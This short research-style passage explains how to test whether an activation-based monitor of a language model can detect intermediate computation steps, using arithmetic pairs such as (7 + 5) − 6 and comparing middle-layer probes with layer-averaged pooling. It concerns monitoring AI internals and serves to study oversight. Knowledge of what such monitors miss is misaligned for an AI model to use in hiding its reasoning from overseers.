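Planted signals can show what a monitor can detect, but not how often real models produce such signals. To measure that, researchers need tasks with known intermediate steps. For example, (7 + 5) − 6 and (2 + 9) − 5 both equal 6, but the first passes through 12 and the second through 11. Researchers could train a monitor on many such pairs to classify the intermediate result as odd or even, then test it on new numbers. If the monitor can do this from the middle layers but not from the mean across layers, pooling has lost a step that the model itself computed.
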